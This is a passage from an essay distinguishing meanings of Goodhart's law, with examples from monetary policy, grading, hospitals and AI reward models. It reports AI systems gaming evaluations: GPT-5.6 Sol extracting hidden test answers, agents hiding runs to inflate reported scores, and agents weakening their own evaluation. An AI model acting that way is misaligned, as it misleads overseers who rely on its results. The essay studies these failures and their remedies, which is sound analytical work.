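Each meaning can describe an event: a relationship fails when it is used for control, a measure becomes less reliable because it is made a target, or someone Goodharts. Judging by these cases, none of the three events guarantees either of the others.

The M3 equations show that a relationship the Bank of England relied on could fail without a measure becoming a target and without anyone Goodharting. If the Bank had a private target in 1971, the case would be a weaker counterexample to Strathern's formulation, but that target would not by itself show that anyone was Goodharting.

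The degree example does the same for a spoiled target. Employers learned less from the grade, even though marks followed learning as closely as before. The example works only if we judge the grade by how well it separates applicants, rather than by whether it certifies what they know.

Goodharting can occur without a target, as Sol and the CoastRunners boat both show. It can also leave a relationship intact across the whole group from which people derived it. Three of 41 NHS trusts deliberately misreported their waiting lists, but the Audit Commission still found the national trends reliable. Sol's case came out differently because METR was measuring a single system, so there were no honest results from other systems to outweigh the false ones.

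Whether anyone meets the target is a separate question. Bristol's eye specialists met theirs, but other patients were worse off as a result. Many A&E departments missed their target in 2011/12, even though some could have reached it by altering a few more records. Almost a quarter of hospitals fell short by less than two percentage points, which Gruber and colleagues take as a sign that false recording was limited.

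All three meanings sometimes apply to the same case. When ambulance staff changed a recorded response time from eight and a half minutes to just under eight, they improved the figure without helping the patient. In trusts where this was common, reported times near the limit stopped matching real ones, and a measure with a target became worse.

This coincidence becomes a rule under three assumptions: the relationship in question is the one between the proxy and the goal, a "good" measure is one that follows the goal across cases, and control takes the form of a target. The failures that Goodhart and Strathern described are then the same event. Goodharting can cause it, but only if it is common enough and uneven enough. If every ambulance trust had subtracted exactly one minute from every response time, all the figures would have been false, but reported and real times would still have been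 perfectly correlated.

Goodharting in the narrow sense is also Goodharting in the broad sense whenever the goal suffers. The reverse does not always hold. The candidate who scored 4 took the test honestly, but her employer may still have lost by relying on it.

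## What goes wrong when one meaning is taken for another

In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Dan Davies reads Goodhart's law as a warning against using a proxy to control something hidden, as when a central bank that cannot observe the whole economy tries to influence it by changing the money supply. Someone who knows the law only as a proverb might take the British experience as proof that targets are a mistake, but Davies replies that Goodhart could hardly have believed this, given his job at a central bank.

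### Davies and the thermostat

Davies gives two examples in which the proverb, taken literally, is false. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and has a target for it, yet the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. For a government that wants to eliminate smallpox, the number of infections is a very good measure of progress, however complicated the society in which the disease spreads. Davies explains that the proverb fails in these cases because the target is set on the thing people care about.

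The thermostat also works because nobody is trying to fool it. If office workers who feel cold hang a bag of ice on it, the reading drops and the heating stays on, even though the target is still the room's temperature. Davies acknowledges this and regards gaming as a separate and "much more general and complicated" problem, so aiming directly at the goal removes only one of the dangers.

Davies also doubts that a large organisation can do without targets. A university that wants to admit more women has to count them, and he asks how acting whenever the count is too low differs from having a quota. He admits that the argument isn't completely rigorous, but it is hard to see how anyone could manage a large system without acting on some number.

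Davies applies his reading to schools as well. He thinks people who complain about "teaching to the test" should instead complain that the test doesn't cover the outcomes they want, since teaching to a test that did would simply be teaching. This is good advice where someone can write such a test, but a test of a few hours can't cover everything a school is for.

Davies gets one detail of the history wrong. He says that M0, the monetary base, broke down when the authorities used it as a target. But the equation that failed worst in Hacche's 1974 tests was for M3, and Britain had no public money target until years later. The target in his account comes from the proverb he is correcting rather than from the events of 1972. The difference between M0 and M3 matters for explaining the failure, because M0 is almost entirely notes and coin, and banks could not bid for banknotes as they did for the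 deposits in M3. The mistake does not affect Davies's main point, since M3 was just as much a stand-in for spending and prices.

Davies addresses one confusion, between a warning about stand-ins and a warning about targets. The broader argument for separating the three meanings starts from the fact that each failure can occur without the others. The distinction matters in practice only if the failures need different remedies, or if people draw conclusions from the name that only one of the meanings supports.

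### Remedies for different failures

When a relationship fails, one remedy is to stop relying on it and target the goal directly. Central banks did this when they replaced money growth targets with inflation targets, as Britain did in 1992. In October 2022, British consumer prices were 11 per cent higher than a year earlier, against a target of 2 per cent. The price index still measured inflation, so everyone could see how badly the Bank of England had missed its target. With a money growth target, the Bank might have met its target that year and reported success.

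A central bank with an inflation target still relies on statistical regularities. To set an interest rate, it needs some idea of how that rate will affect inflation a year or two later, and this relationship can change too. But if it does, the error shows up in the figure the bank has promised to control.

Some goals can't be measured directly when a decision is made. A lender can't observe today whether an applicant will repay next year, so it must rely on a relationship between what it can observe and repayment, and allow for how applicants respond. Hennessy and Goodhart do this with their corrected credit formula, and note that Björkegren and co-authors had already tried a related method in a real-world experiment.

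When a measure no longer distinguishes between people or systems, its users need a finer measure or a new one. Leading AI models scored far lower on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro at its release than comparable models did on SWE-bench Verified, so the newer benchmark left plenty of room to distinguish better systems from worse ones. The improvement may not last. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a fixed benchmark samples a fixed range of problems, so a high score can't show how a model will perform when the problems change. The new benchmark will also lose value if its answers leak into training data.

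An exploited proxy is a different problem, and one remedy is a better proxy. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the quality of the reward model matters. They cleaned a widely used set of human choices with the help of GPT-4, then measured how often various reward models agreed with the cleaned data.

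Some reward models did worse than chance. Of the four that Liu and colleagues then used for training, the weakest, Beaver-7B, picked the preferred answer in only 46 per cent of the pairs in a mixed test set, while the best, Starling-7B, did so in 78 per cent. The language models trained against them scored −8.5 and −7.5 respectively, where higher is better, and the two models in between followed the same order. On questions that tested helpfulness, however, the model trained with the second-best reward model scored highest. The final scores were also reward scores, not human judgements, so the experiment used one proxy to check another.

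Developers can also optimise less. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as judged by a more reliable one. Stopping earlier would avoid the decline, but developers have to notice it first. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that they usually watch the reward and how far the model has moved from its starting point. The reward keeps rising and the distance stays within its limit, so only a separate evaluation reveals the decline. Teams often omit that evaluation or leave it until the end of training.

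Using several measures may make them harder to exploit. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends this, together with accounts from the people affected. It gives the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. The paper doesn't report whether the change worked, and it advises against combining such criteria into a single score, which would again give people one number to exploit.

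Inspection works by making exploitation less profitable. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a researcher who divides effort between doing sound work and making a paper look good. Reviewers properly check a share *q* of papers and judge the rest partly by appearances. If *e* is the share of effort that goes into sound work, the researcher's expected score is

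*f*(*e*) + (1 − *q*)*γ*(1 − *e*),

where *f* is the return on sound work and *γ* is the return on appearances when nobody checks. Suppose that *f*(*e*) = 2*e* − *e*²/2 and *γ* = 3. If reviewers check nothing, the researcher does best by putting all the effort into appearances. If they check half of the papers, half of the effort goes into sound work, and if they check two-thirds, all of it does. You and colleagues therefore recommend random audits of accepted papers, though they have a model of the benefits and not a trial.

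A remedy that suits one failure can be useless for another, or even harmful.

| Remedy | M3 in 1972 | The 2.1 after better teaching | GPT-5.6 Sol's test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at the goal itself | Helps: the Bank would judge policy by spending and prices | No help: marks already follow learning | Not available: nobody can observe ability directly |
| Use a finer or harder measure | No help: a more exact count of M3 would mislead just as much | Helps: employers can ask for marks | No help if Sol can extract the new answers too |
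| Optimise less | Nothing to reduce: nobody was searching for a high M3 | Harmful: the department would have to teach less well | Might help, if training rewarded similar tricks |
| Inspect behaviour | No help: nobody was faking the figure | No help: the marks were honest | Helps, as far as the testers can detect cheating |

The candidate who scored 4 but had an expected value of 2 shows how choosing the wrong meaning can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an employer hires the best scorer out of a thousand such applicants, is disappointed, and blames Goodhart's law. If he decides that he optimised too hard and considers only ten applicants next time, the expected value of his hire falls from about 2.3 to about 1.1. He should have kept searching among a thousand and halved their scores to estimate their value.

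### Errors of inference

Some AI papers credit Goodhart with Strathern's words. You et al. cite the 1984 reprint of Goodhart's paper for the statement that a measure can stop being good when it becomes a target. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites the same reprint, along with Manheim and Garrabrant, for a sentence nearly identical to Strathern's.

Other papers are more careful about attribution. Thomas and Uminsky cite Strathern for the popular wording, Landgrebe and Smith separate her version from Goodhart's, and Majka and El-Mhamdi credit Goodhart, Hoskin and Strathern with different contributions. These few papers are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common the misattribution is.

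Attributing a quotation to the wrong person is often harmless. The model by You and colleagues, for example, would be the same whoever had written the sentence. Treating the law as evidence is a more serious mistake. *Evaluation Blindness* claims that Goodhart's law "predicts" that a measure used as a target will cease to be a good one, and that language models exploiting their reward models are an instance of this. But Goodhart based his remark on money equations, which are not evidence of how a language model responds to training. The evidence in that passage comes from Gao and colleagues' experiment and does not depend on Goodhart's remark.

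The supposed prediction is also too general to be useful. It is the same for every reward, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the harm depends on how common large errors are, so a developer deciding when to stop training needs to know about those errors.

A different mistake is to conclude from examples of reward hacking that all metrics fail. Thomas and Uminsky come close to it with their principle that metrics "can, and will, be gamed". They describe essay-grading software that gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish, and staff at the American bank Wells Fargo who opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts under pressure to sell customers more products. These failures are serious, but examples of failure can't show how often metrics succeed. Thomas and Uminsky themselves say people should not abandon metrics altogether.

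The mathematics doesn't support the general conclusion either. Majka and El-Mhamdi include a category called "no Goodhart", in which the proxy stays informative however hard someone optimises it and the goal rises to its maximum. This can happen when extreme values of the goal are much more common than extreme errors.

Readers can also easily mistake a statistical effect for intent. Suppose a company has an AI system test 20 versions of a method, each with a true score of 50, and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2. The best of the 20 scores will average about 53.7 even if no run involves cheating, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) calls this kind of excess an "overfitting tax".

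An AI agent could produce the same 53.7 by running one version 20 times in private and reporting only the best result, an exploit that Akhbari lists. In both cases, a fresh run would probably reveal that the score was too high, but the company would need a record of the agent's actions to tell which had occurred. The company could correct the honest result by rerunning the winner, but in the agent's case it would also have to stop the agent from hiding runs.

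Akhbari blurs this distinction when arguing that the tax is "not only theoretical". The paper cites an audit that found fabricated or invalid results in eight of ten tasks, and METR's list of 103 cases in which models bypassed or ignored a task's constraints. This evidence shows that AI agents break rules, but it doesn't measure how much honest selection inflates a score.

### The Goodhart and Campbell regimes

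In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) use the two men's names to distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the "Goodhart regime", the evaluation stays fixed, and the agent moves effort from unchecked qualities to checked ones.

Suppose clarity and accuracy matter equally in a report, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent with 10 units of effort should spend 5 on each, for a total value of 4.47. If the evaluator checks only clarity, and the agent therefore gives accuracy half as much weight as clarity, it will spend 8 units on clarity and 2 on accuracy. Clarity rises from 2.24 to 2.83, accuracy falls from 2.24 to 1.41, and the total falls to 4.24.

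Wang and Huang prove that, on their assumptions, an agent always loses some value in this way, and they conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their theorem does not show that the loss will be large, and in the example it is only about 5 per cent. A reader could still mistake the theorem for a proof that evaluation never works.

In this regime, better evaluation helps. If the evaluator gave accuracy the same weight as clarity, the agent would go back to putting 5 units into each. But Wang and Huang expect complete evaluation to require a lot of resources, because combinations of tools create new qualities to check. If every pair of tools interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 qualities to evaluate, and one with 20 has at least 210.

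In the "Campbell regime", the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to assess. A capable agent could then weaken the evaluation faster than people improve it. Wang and Huang suggest that agents switch to this behaviour above some level of capability, and that making them more capable beyond that level could leave people worse off. They present these claims as conjectures and acknowledge that their proof is incomplete.

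The distinction is useful because it identifies when a standard remedy might stop working, but the labels are a poor fit for what Goodhart and Campbell wrote. Wang and Huang cite neither man. Goodhart described a relationship that collapses when it is used for control, and in the British case the rules for banks had changed, whereas the "Goodhart regime" assumes that the evaluation stays fixed and effort shifts. Wang and Huang acknowledge that this idea comes from work on incentives by the economists Holmström and Milgrom.

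Campbell's phrase "corruption pressures" suits an agent that undermines its evaluation, but his law also covers distortion of whatever the indicator monitors. His example was schools that make test scores the goal of their teaching. Teachers who concentrate on the tested topics leave the test itself intact, so his example belongs in the "Goodhart regime". GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden answers fits neither regime neatly, because it involved more than a shift of effort and did not depend on making the work harder to assess.

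### The case for one broad term

People can still use one name for all three. Words change their meaning without doing much harm. Physicists kept the word "atom", which originally meant something indivisible, after they learned to split atoms. Goodhart himself is not strict about his law. He came to treat Strathern's wording as a restatement of his idea, and in 2023 he and Hennessy applied the 1975 sentence to people who manipulate a credit score.

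Many of the cases also share a structure. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post on an AI forum, describes someone who notices a statistical relationship between two quantities and cares about the second. This person changes the first and expects the second to follow as before, but it does not. The description fits both a central bank that restrains money to restrain spending and a developer who rewards points to get a boat to race.

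In an abstract reproduced in the blog post *proxy failure is inherent risk in goal* (2023), John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza ask whether similar effects in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology are only superficially alike. They propose that a single mechanism, "proxy failure", underlies Goodhart's law, the cobra effect and others. If they are right, the different names refer to the same problem, noticed in different fields.

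A broad term is also useful before anything has gone wrong. A hospital manager considering a waiting-time target doesn't know whether staff will alter records, neglect other patients or work faster. If the dangers share one familiar name, she may consider them all, whereas three technical names could lead her to check for only one. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies suggests that anyone who has to ask whether a metric is subject to Goodhart's law probably needs a more structural change. He cites a backgammon proverb that a player who can't choose between two moves should look for a third, better one. On this view, a manager can act on her suspicion without working out which version of the law applies.

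These are good reasons to keep the broad name as a warning, but they are less convincing when there is a failure to repair. The forum post's description fits both M3 and the boat. A different reward might have fixed the boat, but the Bank had no reward to change. Employers found the 2.1 less useful too, but the description doesn't cover that case, because the department improved its teaching and its students learned more, as it had hoped.

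It is less clear how much harm the confusion does in practice. You and colleagues credit the proverb to the wrong person, but the random audits they propose are a sensible response to gaming. *Evaluation Blindness* treats the law as a prediction, but it also cites an experiment and recognises that developers need a separate evaluation.
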